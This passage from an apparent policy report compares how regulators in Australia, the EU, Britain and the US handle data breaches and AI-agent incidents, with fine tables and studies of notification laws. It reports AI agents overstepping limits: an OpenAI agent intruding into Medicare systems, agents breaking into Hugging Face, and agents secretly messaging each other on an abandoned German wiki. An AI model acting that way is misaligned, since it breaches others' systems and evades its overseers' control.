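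The review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting by a fixed deadline. It also suggested protecting companies that report promptly. Australia already limits how government agencies can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack, so that companies aren't afraid their reports will help regulators build a case against them. Extending that protection to developers makes some sense, because they see incidents that nobody else can. But a developer would be reporting harm that its own product had done to others, unlike a company that is the victim of an ordinary hack. If the protection were too broad, OpenAI could have shielded itself from the Medicare case by reporting the incident better.

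The most novel proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has used this approach since 2024 against companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. It would avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors would argue about testing and containment instead of what somebody knew. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

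The difficulty is deciding how much harm the offence should require. Albanese described the direct consequences of the Medicare intrusion as minor, and he did not directly say whether the proposed laws would have covered it. An offence that required serious harm would probably not cover a case like this one, while an offence without that limit could apply to an agent that read a few settings files. The proposal, as the review describes it, would apply to the company. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

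### The German wiki

The agents on the German-language wiki wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months, passing messages to one another on a site that people had stopped using. Outside researchers discovered the posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, described it as misalignment and said the industry should agree standards for reporting such events. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they said anything.

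There is no evidence that the posts exposed or altered anyone's personal data, so the GDPR's breach rules probably did not apply. The AI Act covers serious incidents caused by powerful models, whatever data was involved.

### The duty to report under the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

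- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third item matters for data breaches because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. If an agent copied a hospital's patient files and this put the developer in breach of the GDPR, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office as well as to a data protection authority.

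"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets fixed deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed the whole code.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
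| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The AI Act does not apply in Australia. If its five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 17 August, because it knew of the intrusion by 12 August. It sent the email 24 days after that deadline. But a company that does not notice an incident has no deadline. Outsiders found the wiki, and OpenAI had to be told about its own agents by Hugging Face.

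The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, according to TNW. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Based on press reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, its maximum would be roughly $390 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider for careless as well as intentional violations, and for giving it incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. It can also restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal, which would hurt a developer more than most fines.

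The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026. The agents used the wiki in the spring of 2026, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct then would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI knew about the incident and its report was still overdue after 2 August. The date of the report therefore matters, but the Commission has not disclosed it.

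### Incidents without harm, models without customers

Two gaps in the Act may have left OpenAI with no duty to report. The wiki incident did no measurable harm. Thousands of messages on an abandoned site hardly amount to serious damage to property, and there is no evidence that the agents harmed anyone's rights. OpenAI could also argue that there was no serious security breach. But if a company cannot say what its agents are doing, regulators have good reason to want a report before anyone gets hurt. A duty that starts only after serious harm leaves out near misses, although aviation safety authorities have long relied on near-miss reports. Australia's planned rule on misaligned behaviour would cover the wiki incident.

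The other gap concerns unreleased models. The duties in Article 55 apply to models on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches that market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model it never released. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki also used an unreleased model.

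The Commission could argue against this reading that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", since agents that post on a public website are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing narrowly, as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has a stronger argument in one of the Act's introductory recitals, under which a company's own model used for purely internal processes is exempt only if the use does not affect people's rights, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide a court's reading but cannot override the articles, so a developer would still have a reasonable chance of winning.

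OpenAI filed a report anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. He stressed that a report must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, and said the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. It is also unclear which obligation OpenAI thought it was meeting. If it reported voluntarily, the filing sets no precedent for developers that would rather not report. The Commission had announced no enforcement step when it confirmed the filing, and no fine over the wiki is publicly known.

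### The British regulator's position

*Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes the ICO's early October statement on autonomous AI as a strong warning that companies must still protect personal data when the technology acts by itself. Greater autonomy does not excuse poor compliance, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*. The ICO also asked for evidence on how organisations manage the risks of AI agents, including agents that get past protections.

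That month the ICO reportedly made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. An enquiry is a much lighter step than a formal investigation, and there is no public sign that any of the four faces a penalty over an agent. If informal answers don't satisfy the ICO, it can issue an information notice, which legally requires a reply. Knowingly giving a false answer to such a notice is a crime, so British law would cover conduct like Joe Sullivan's at Uber.

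The ICO also obtained commitments from ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, to be more open, strengthen users' rights and assess their safeguards more rigorously. The commitments mostly concern personal data used to train models, so they would not have prevented an intrusion like the one in Australia. The ICO is investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over harmful content from its Grok model.

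The ICO's principle is easy to apply when a bank lets an agent handle customers' accounts and the agent leaks their data. The bank is the controller and cannot blame the software, just as Bee Cheng Hiang could not blame the tool that wrote its email program. The principle is harder to apply to a developer whose agent gets into someone else's system. The ICO would first have to show that the developer was the controller of whatever data the agent collected, and that British law covered processing on servers abroad. In October 2025 a British tribunal took a broad view of the law's reach abroad in the ICO's case against Clearview AI. But Clearview deliberately collected faces for a service it sold, while OpenAI did not set out to collect medical records.

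## Fines and political response compared across the cases

No regulator has yet fined a company over an intrusion by an AI agent, so any estimate of a possible fine has to start from older breaches. The table below compares them with the AI cases. Where an authority acted for people in one region, the count includes only those people. Shares of turnover are based on worldwide revenue in the year before the penalty, and the time to a penalty is measured from when the organisation discovered the breach.

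| Case | People affected | Penalty | Per person | Share of turnover | Years to penalty | Individuals punished | Political consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, US | 147 million | $575 million | $3.90 | 17% | 2.0 | Two, for insider trading | Hearings, free credit freezes, indictment of four Chinese officers |
| Equifax, Britain | 13.8 million | £11.7 million | £0.85 | 0.3% | 1.1 and 6.2 | None | Little |
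| Cambridge Analytica, US | Up to 87 million worldwide | $5.1 billion | $59 | 9% | 3.6 | None fined | Hearings, California's privacy law |
| Facebook scraping, Ireland | 86 million | €265 million, under appeal | €3.10 | 0.2% | 1.6 | None | Little |
| Facebook login tokens, Ireland | 3 million | €251 million, under appeal | €84 | 0.2% | 6.2 | None | Little |
| Marriott, Britain for the EU | 30.1 million records | £18.4 million | £0.61 | 0.1% | 1.9 | None | Little |
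| Marriott, US | 131.5 million | $52 million | $0.40 | 0.2% | 5.9 | None | Senate hearing, public accusation against China |
| Uber, worldwide | 57 million | $150 million | $2.60 | 1.9% | 1.9 | Security chief and a hacker | Senate hearing |
| US personnel office | 22 million | $63 million in compensation | $2.90 | n/a | About 7 | None | Director's resignation, identity protection for victims |
| Bulgarian tax agency | 6 million | €2.6 million | €0.43 | n/a | 0.1 | None known | Minister's apology |
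| ChatGPT leak, Italy | 440 | €15 million, annulled | None | None | 1.8 | None | Little |
| Bee Cheng Hiang, Singapore | 95,000 | None | None | None | 0.4, to a formal promise | None | None |
| Mexican agencies | Unknown | None | None | n/a | n/a | None | Official denials |
| Agent attack in Spain | Unknown | None so far | None | n/a | n/a | None | None |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | None so far | None | n/a | n/a | None | Criticism from staff |
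| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | None known | None so far | None | n/a | n/a | None | Condemnation by state officials |
| OpenAI agent, Australia | None known | None | None | n/a | n/a | None | Prime minister's condemnation, new laws planned |

For Equifax, $575 million divided by 147 million people is about $3.90 each. But $300 million of that was a fund for consumers, and the remaining $275 million penalty comes to $1.87 each. If the fund had grown to its maximum, the total would have been $700 million, or $4.76 each.

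Other choices change the amount per person much more. Ireland's fine over the stolen login tokens comes to €84 for each European account but less than €9 for each account worldwide. Uber paid $2.60 for each person in the stolen files, but nearly $250 for each American driver whose licence number leaked. Marriott counted guest records, and some guests had several. The FTC's $5 billion penalty also covered conduct unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. The payment over the US personnel office breach compensated people who had lost money, so it is not a penalty in the usual sense.

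Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI covered much more than the ChatGPT leak, so dividing it by the 440 Italians whom OpenAI notified gives a meaningless figure of about €34,000 each. South Korea's fine over the same leak was only $2,800, or about $4 per person, which is almost the same per-person amount as Equifax's.

Regulators also do not set fines at a fixed rate per victim. In the same month, the same regulator fined British Airways about £47 per person and Marriott 61 pence per record. The fines were similar in size, but Marriott's breach was far larger. The penalty per person therefore mostly reflects the number of people affected. The share of turnover is a better guide to how hard a company was hit. The British and Irish penalties on Equifax, Marriott and Facebook were all between 0.1% and 0.3% of turnover, while the American ones in the table ranged from 0.2% to 17%.

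### Does the EU fine more than the United States?

The biggest penalties in the table are American. The largest GDPR fine to date is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending personal data to the United States. The FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook was about three and a half times as large. Regulators in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Britain had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). At the survey's exchange rate, the FTC penalty equals about 60% of that total.

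Equifax and Uber also contradict the claim, since both paid far more in the United States than in Europe. But they are weak tests of the present system because European regulators had to apply laws from before the GDPR. Marriott is the fairest comparison, and in that case the American states collected more in total while the ICO collected more per person.

The later Facebook leaks support the claim. Ireland fined the company €516 million in total over the scraped profiles and the stolen login tokens, and no American regulator has announced a separate penalty for either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the FTC's $5 billion settlement in 2019 may also have covered the token theft. It released Facebook from consumer protection claims that the agency already knew about, and the theft had been public for months by then.

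A first offender may pay the FTC nothing and still face a large fine in Europe, while a company that has broken an FTC order, or whose breach unites most of the states in one coalition, can pay much more in America. Neither Europe nor the United States has collected a significant sum from an AI company over a breach.

### Is the political response faster?

Political responses have usually come before penalties. Equifax's chief executive left within three weeks of the breach announcement and testified to Congress the following month, while the settlement took two years. Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate less than a month after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and the FTC's penalty came 15 months later. In Australia, the prime minister condemned OpenAI within days of his office hearing about the Medicare intrusion.

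Comparing how quickly politicians condemn a company with how quickly regulators fine it is slightly unfair, because a politician can condemn a company without proving anything. New laws are a better comparison, and in the two main American cases they came before the settlement or fine. Congress made credit freezes free 14 months before the Equifax settlement, and California passed its privacy act 13 months before the FTC fined Facebook.

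The exceptions are mostly cases in which a single regulator dealt with a simple domestic problem. Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after the leak. Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the tax agency in about six weeks, after the finance minister had apologised but before any new law. Singapore's regulator settled with Bee Cheng Hiang in four months, without any political response. A quick penalty can also be large. South Korea fined SK Telecom about $4.20 per subscriber roughly four months after the company discovered its breach in April 2025.

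Uber settled with the states ten months after it disclosed its breach, and Congress held a hearing but passed no law in response. In the Equifax case, one political response came after the penalty, when prosecutors charged the Chinese officers seven months after the company settled. In Mexico, nobody has responded quickly, because the agencies deny that anything happened that requires a response.

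### Does politics change the law more than fines do?

Political pressure produced the two clearest legislative changes, and Australia's plans may add a third. None of the fines led directly to a new statute. But political efforts often failed too. Warren and Warner's bill to penalise credit bureaus never passed, the hearing with Marriott's chief executive led to no new law, and the United States still has no general privacy law after a decade of such breaches. California's act also owed much to one property developer's threat to force a popular vote.

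Companies that contested their fines changed some of the rules. British Airways and Marriott got the ICO to change how it calculates fines. OpenAI's appeal produced the first ruling on which regulator takes over a case if the company opens a European office while it is under way. Settlements like Equifax's produce no such rulings.

The Bulgarian case contradicts the claim most clearly. Neither the minister's apology nor the fine changed the law, but VB's lawsuit for about €510 led the Court of Justice to rule that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that ruling applies across the EU. The FTC's order against Facebook is a different kind of exception because it changed only one company's duties, but it imposed controls on Zuckerberg that none of the hearings had achieved.

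### What European regulators impose, and what they collect

DLA Piper counted about €1.2 billion in fines in the year to January 2026, roughly the same as the year before. The survey leaves out fines that regulators keep confidential, and the firm notes that courts in most countries have overturned some fines on appeal.

One or two decisions can determine a year's total fines. Ireland imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), and €530 million of that was a single fine on TikTok over transfers of data to China. In France, CNIL's *Annual report* (2026) records 83 sanctions worth nearly €487 million in 2025 and attributes the unprecedented total to two of them.

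Most of the money on the Data Protection Commission's list of Irish fines has little to do with breaches. Facebook's four breach and scraping cases add up to €624 million, about 15% of the €4.04 billion total, and the largest fines concern data transfers, children's accounts and the legal basis for advertising. In France, security failures accounted for nearly 30% of sanctions in 2025, or about 25, while organisations reported 6,167 breaches, roughly 250 for each of those sanctions. The ratio is rough because a sanction often concerns a breach from an earlier year, but it suggests that most organisations that report a breach never pay a fine. Regulators can also fine a company without a leak. DLA Piper describes a €30 million German fine on a telecommunications company for weak login checks, although nobody had notified a breach.

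Ireland is responsible for more than half of all GDPR fines by value, so it matters that it has collected only about €20 million, or half of 1%. Two news reports from January 2026, The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) and RTÉ (2026), give the yearly figures:

| Year | Fines imposed | Money collected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
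| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

Both outlets probably misread the second sum as the part of that year's fines that companies have paid. It seems to be the money received during the year, whenever the regulator set the fines, because the €582,500 for 2024 exactly equals the total of three fines on the regulator's list that date from December 2022 to June 2023. The list also records all six fines from 2020 as collected. The overall total is still right, and it is very low.

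The list also shows that councils, universities and small firms have mostly paid their fines. Every fine above €17 million is under appeal, and the €17 million fine, which Meta paid, makes up most of what Ireland has received. The companies may lose their appeals, but a contested fine can take years to collect, whereas Facebook paid the FTC nine months after agreeing to its $5 billion penalty.

### Do fines and falling share prices change behaviour?

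Investors react to fines. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, studied 25 announcements, mostly involving European companies. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from general market movements and found an average loss of about 1% over periods of up to three days. For a company worth €20 billion, that is €200 million, and in almost all cases the loss far exceeded the fine. The sample is small, and the period is too short to show whether prices later recovered. Facebook's share price, by contrast, rose on the news of its $5 billion penalty, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

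*Hacking corporate reputations* reports falls of 1% to 1.5% around data breaches, and finds that the companies then improved their IT security. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compares job advertisements and finds that breached companies sought more security staff than other companies did, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Bana and colleagues consider the increase in hiring small for attacks of that severity. Companies that attracted more public attention were more likely to hire security staff, with a weaker effect for lawyers and publicists. This finding gives some support to hearings and press coverage, which attract attention even when they lead to no law.

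Customers are less reliable at punishing companies for breaches. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined the American retailer Home Depot, which lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used 20 weeks of debit card sales, processed by one large bank, from 302 stores. Since the breach affected every store, they compared the 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where they could easily shop elsewhere, but the researchers found no difference.

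This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sales estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of about 16%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a fall of much more than 5%. Home Depot sold about $80 billion a year in its stores, so a lasting loss of even 3% would have been $2.4 billion a year in sales, and this method could easily have missed it.

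Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, found that revenue fell after a hospitality company exposed more than 380 million records, but only for about two months. The company was probably Marriott, which put its breach at up to 383 million records in January 2019. A hotel guest can switch chains more easily than a borrower can leave Equifax, so two months probably overstates how long revenue would fall in other industries.

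The best evidence that stricter law itself changes spending comes from the start of the GDPR. In a sample of 1,013 firms, Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto compared American companies that had to comply with the GDPR to companies in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already had strict rules. According to a summary by the University of East Anglia, the companies under the GDPR invested more in data protection and reported about ten fewer breaches a year between them. They also lost 0.6% to 1.1% of their market value in the week the law took effect, and their sales grew more slowly afterwards.

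The two groups in Motoki and Pinto's comparison might have diverged even without the law, because banks and hospitals attract different attackers from shipping or business services firms. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of the law's provisions. None of these studies separates the effect of a fine from the effects of the breach, the lawsuits and the bad publicity. A company that has just lost millions of records has reasons to spend more on security even if the regulator does nothing.

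### Did notification laws reduce identity theft?

American states adopted breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

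Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and six-month period. They controlled for permanent differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment, other fraud complaints and credit freeze laws. They found no sign that the states with the most identity theft had passed their laws first, which would have distorted the comparison. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 5.7%.

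In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) later studied a longer period, 2005 to 2019, and disagreed. They also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. They did not find that the laws reduced the number or size of breaches, whichever type of law a state had chosen.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, looked at individual provisions and came to a more favourable conclusion. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, chosen to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft. The estimated effect is the difference in identity theft between the two after adoption.

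| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Any notification law (the state's first) | −5.6% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must report even low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

These are averages, and some states moved in the opposite direction. States may also adopt several provisions in the same bill, so the method can attribute one provision's effect to another. Kesari's method does have an advantage over the older technique used in the other two studies, which can distort results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time. The laws probably help somewhat, by a tenth at most, and notifying a regulator probably helps more than notifying only the victims.

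The table is relevant to the EU's Digital Omnibus but doesn't settle the argument over it. The finding on regulators is a reason to keep them informed. The finding on low-risk breaches supports the Commission's position, but Kesari studied exemptions for breaches with little risk of harm, while the Omnibus would exempt every breach below high risk.

The French regulator, CNIL, has used the American results to estimate what the GDPR saved. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) multiplies a 2.5% to 6.1% reduction in identity theft by the cost of identity theft, which gives €585 million to €1.4 billion in avoided losses across the EU since 2018. It attributes 82% of that benefit to companies. The calculation assumes that notices have the same effect on European criminals as they had on American ones years earlier, and CNIL has an obvious interest in a high figure. The estimate counts only identity theft,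 so the true benefit could be larger.

### Why reported breaches can rise while security improves

European regulators received an average of 443 breach notices a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363, according to DLA Piper. The firm's survey attributes the rise to malicious attacks in one place but calls the cause unclear in another, which is the safer view. New EU laws on reporting cyber incidents took effect in the same period and may have prompted companies to report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. The firm also had to extrapolate because many countries supplied data for only part of the year.

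Breach notices can rise even when breaches fall. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 breaches in one year and report 40% of them, which makes 400 notices. The next year they suffer 900, but a new law raises the reporting rate to 60%. Regulators then receive 540 notices, 35% more than the year before. Nobody knows the true reporting rate in any country, because nobody can count the breaches that companies don't report or don't notice.

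Romanosky and colleagues chose not to measure breaches directly because a notification law automatically increases the number on record. The same problem affects Vaaler and Greenwood's finding that breaches did not fall, which could mean that the laws failed or that better reporting offset a real fall. Identity theft complaints are a better measure but have a milder form of the same problem, because people who have just received a breach notice may be more likely to check their bank statements and complain.

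The number of breach notices is a poor guide to the number of people involved, as Spain's monthly figures show. AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) records 2,933 notices in 2024 and 2,765 in 2025, a fall of 6%. Yet the number of people whom organisations said they had told, or would tell, about a breach rose from 97 million to 209 million. Spain has about 49 million residents, so many of them must have been counted in several breaches.

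In July 2026, organisations filed 919 breach notices with Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), more than three times as many as in July 2025, but the number of people informed fell from 9.5 million to 1.4 million. The AEPD attributes much of the increase in notices to hotels and the suppliers of their booking software. Criminals steal reservation data from them and use it to demand payment from guests. Of the notices filed through the AEPD's online form, 45% involved fewer than 100 people.

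None of these statistics can show whether AI is making breaches more common. The published list of categories on the Spanish form includes phishing, ransomware and lost post, but not attacks that use AI. The trend will be even harder to identify if the Digital Omnibus becomes law, because the number of notices would probably fall even if security had not improved.

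## What the precedents imply for AI enforcement

Regulators have usually penalised the organisation the data was stolen from, as they did with Equifax, Marriott and Uber. They can easily apply the same approach when the attacker uses AI tools. It is harder to apply to the company that made the AI, which may never have held the victims' records, so in some incidents nobody would have to pay anything.

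### The organisation that loses the data

Article 32 of the GDPR requires a controller to plan for AI-assisted attacks once they are a normal risk, but it is harder to determine what that plan must contain.

*Offensive AI*, a post published by the Spanish regulator (AEPD) on 28 September 2026, argues that AI agents have almost eliminated the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, and have cut the average time between entering a system and copying its data to minutes. Equifax told its staff in 2017 to patch within 48 hours. A company that met that target today could still be too late, so appropriate security has to depend more on limiting what an intruder can reach, for instance by separating databases and automatically cutting off suspicious accounts. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*, reports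 the agency's view that AI makes attacks faster, larger in scale and more adaptable, but that the techniques are already known.

The same post gives breached organisations a partial defence. The AEPD blames systemic weakness in an infrastructure that is "insecure by design" because everyone grew used to flawed software that users had to keep patching. It is hard to call a mid-sized shop negligent for running the same products as its competitors. But since the Bulgarian case, C-340/21, the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and an organisation that never considered AI-assisted attacks will struggle to do that. The first fines for AI-linked breaches will probably be for familiar failures, such as missing two-factor authentication, that an AI tool found quickly.

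The legal position is clearer for an organisation that runs its own agents. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD's approach is that an agent may carry out the processing, but the law attributes it to whoever deploys the system and decides its purposes. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, adds a better argument. Developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. On this reasoning, the fault for a breach lies in those earlier decisions.

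The AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a guide from February 2026, is more specific. It tells organisations to assume that failures are certain in complex systems and to connect agents to their procedures for handling breaches. It also recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum. An agent may have any two of these abilities without close human supervision, but never all three:

- processing content from sources nobody has checked
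- accessing sensitive information
- taking actions automatically

An assistant that reads incoming email, can search all of a user's files and sends replies on its own breaks the rule. A regulator could easily use the rule as a test of negligence, since a firm that gave an agent all three abilities would have ignored a published warning. In October the agency also advised users to review what their agents remember and have done, according to Europa Press.

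None of this is binding. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* says the ICO's report is not formal guidance, although the ICO planned a statutory code on AI for 2026. PPC Land (2026) makes the same point about the Spanish guide. The law firm Alston & Bird still thinks other European regulators may agree with the AEPD, and it advises companies outside Europe that sell agents to EU customers to follow the guide. Cases should come soon, since the Irish regulator expects more cases to involve agents, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

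### The developer whose own agent breaks in

When a developer's AI agent enters someone else's system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, four kinds of law could apply. None of them requires proof that anyone intended the intrusion.

| Route | Needs personal data? | Main obstacle | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, under US consumer law | No | Finding a specific promise that was false | Equifax, Uber and Facebook settlements |
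| Public nuisance, under US state law | No | Showing harm to the public at large | Lead paint in California |
| Data protection, under the GDPR | Yes | Showing that the developer was a controller | None for an agent intrusion |
| AI Act | No | The incident must be serious, and the model may have to be on the market | None |

Deception claims have the best record, and California's suit relies on one. But they penalize broken promises rather than the intrusion itself, so a developer that promises less faces less legal risk. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act partly solve this problem by requiring the largest developers to write safety plans, which a court can later compare with what they did. Smaller developers can still promise little. A nuisance claim would address the danger directly, but no court has yet applied nuisance law to software that left a test environment.

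Under the GDPR, negligence is now easier to show than it was before July 2026, because a developer that tests agents' hacking skills can no longer claim that an escape is unthinkable. It is still unclear who counts as the controller. The ICO wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", which includes developers, but it also listed the division of roles between controllers and processors as an open risk. A ruling from the European Data Protection Board before a case arises would help.

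Regulators can also change what developers do without proving an infringement. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but promised not to after talks with the regulator. This method works on products that a company wants to sell in Europe, but it would be much weaker against a test that a developer runs in California.

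### Federal moves to override state AI laws

The deception and nuisance claims against OpenAI rest on state law, so their future depends partly on federal policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers burdensome and to deny some broadband funding to states that have them. It also asked for a draft federal law to override such laws.

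An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress had not passed such an override when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, although a broad AI bill was pending.

A federal ban on state AI laws would most obviously target SB 53, which applies only to AI developers. The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law also apply to other businesses, and the ban that the House passed in 2025 exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable systems. California's suit relies on those older laws, so it may survive if Congress enacts such a ban. OpenAI could still argue that a court order on how a laboratory must test its models is, in effect, AI regulation.

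### The developer whose customer misuses a model

When a criminal uses a commercial model to steal from a third party, as in Mexico, the developer's position is closer to a supplier's. Two recent cases show how far regulators have gone against suppliers, but neither covers this situation.

Advanced Computer Software Group provides software to the NHS, Britain's public health service. In August 2022 hackers got into its health and care subsidiary through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication. They took data on 79,404 people, including details of how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) also describes poor patching and inadequate scanning for weaknesses. Advanced was a processor because it handled the data for its customers. Pinsent Masons' *NHS processor fined £3m after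 ransomware data breach* reports that it was the first processor the ICO had fined under the GDPR. Under the earlier law, the ICO could fine only controllers.

The ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million and settled in March 2025 for £3,076,320. It halved the sum partly because Advanced had worked closely with the NHS, the police and the national cybersecurity agency, and Advanced agreed not to appeal. The fine comes to about £39 per person, more than 60 times what Marriott paid per record. Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider* advises companies to consider who is really responsible, because a supplier can no longer assume that its customer will take the blame.

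The ICO could fine Advanced because Advanced held the patients' data. The case is therefore a good precedent for penalizing a developer that runs an agent for a hospital and leaks the hospital's files. The case does not help if a stranger uses the developer's model to attack a hospital, because the developer owes that hospital's patients no duty of security.

In 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden code in updates to Orion, network software sold by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. He let one main claim proceed, which was that a statement on the company's website had described its security as much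 better than Brown and others knew it was. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

The claim against SolarWinds that survived in court was again about a false statement. The SEC never tried to make the company pay for the intrusions into its customers' systems. A developer is also less clearly at fault for misuse of its AI model than SolarWinds was for the Orion breach, because the Orion updates were corrupted, while the model may have worked as designed.

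Criminal law offers little more. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers the supply of hacking programs, but only when the supplier intends them to be used for a crime and they were made mainly for that purpose. Supplying general models like Claude and GPT-4.1 meets neither condition. That leaves negligence, where the strongest case would be against a developer that had seen clear signs of an attack and left the account open.

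### What the new product liability rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A court may order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect.

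The directive helps few victims of a data breach, however. It compensates people, but not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A family could claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but if the agent only copied them, the family would have to rely on the GDPR, because a recital states that privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

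In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The loss to breach victims was limited, because the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the proposal created no new duty to prevent misuse. But the presumption would have helped with the hardest part of a claim over an AI agent, proving why it acted as it did.

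### What carries over to executives

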